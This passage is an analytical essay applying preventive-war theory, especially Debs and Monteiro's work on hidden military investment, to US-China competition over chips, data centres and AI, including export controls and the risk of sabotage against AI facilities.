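A long build gives an opponent time to attack before it is finished. Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) analyses this problem for states that invest in military power. The investment brings strength only after a delay, which can last many years for nuclear weapons, according to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance). During that time the state may already look dangerous but is no stronger than before.

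Debs and Monteiro find that there is no war if the opponent can see a state's investment clearly, because a state that knows it would be attacked doesn't invest. War becomes possible when the state can hide its investment, because it may hope to finish in secret. Its opponent knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, fits this pattern.

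Fabs and large data centres are easy to see from space, so on this argument they should be less likely to cause a war than a secret programme. Algorithms are much easier to hide. If they now contribute more to progress than chips do, as Kaplan believes, a government that counts its rival's data centres learns less about what the rival's AI can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists concealment as one way to make an attack on AGI facilities less likely to succeed, but concealment also gives an opponent more reason to suspect the worst.

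The argument gives the United States little reason to bomb a Chinese fab, because it concerns large and rapid shifts in power, and Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Export controls also let the United States delay China without a war. *Known Unknowns* may overstate the danger more generally. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on the same family of models, finds that they predict too much war because they assume states know how power will shift. Governments actually have to estimate these shifts, and they keep revising their estimates.

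The country that is behind may have the stronger motive to attack. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) point out in *Growth, Import Dependence and War* that in 1941 Japan, the rising power, attacked the West. They argue that dependence on strategic imports can push a follower to strike first. Export controls on chips put China in a somewhat similar position. But Japan could hope to seize and use oil fields, whereas a captured fab in Taiwan would soon need parts and engineers from the countries that had imposed the controls. China could still narrow the gap by destroying production that Nvidia depends on, though it would risk a war between nuclear powers.

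Sabotage is a more plausible danger than open war. Mueller notes that governments may struggle to prove who carried out a cyberattack, damaged a plant or ordered an assassination, which makes retaliation harder to threaten. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI. A government that wrongly thought its rival was months from a decisive breakthrough might attack a data centre, even if Fearon is right that no breakthrough in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence.
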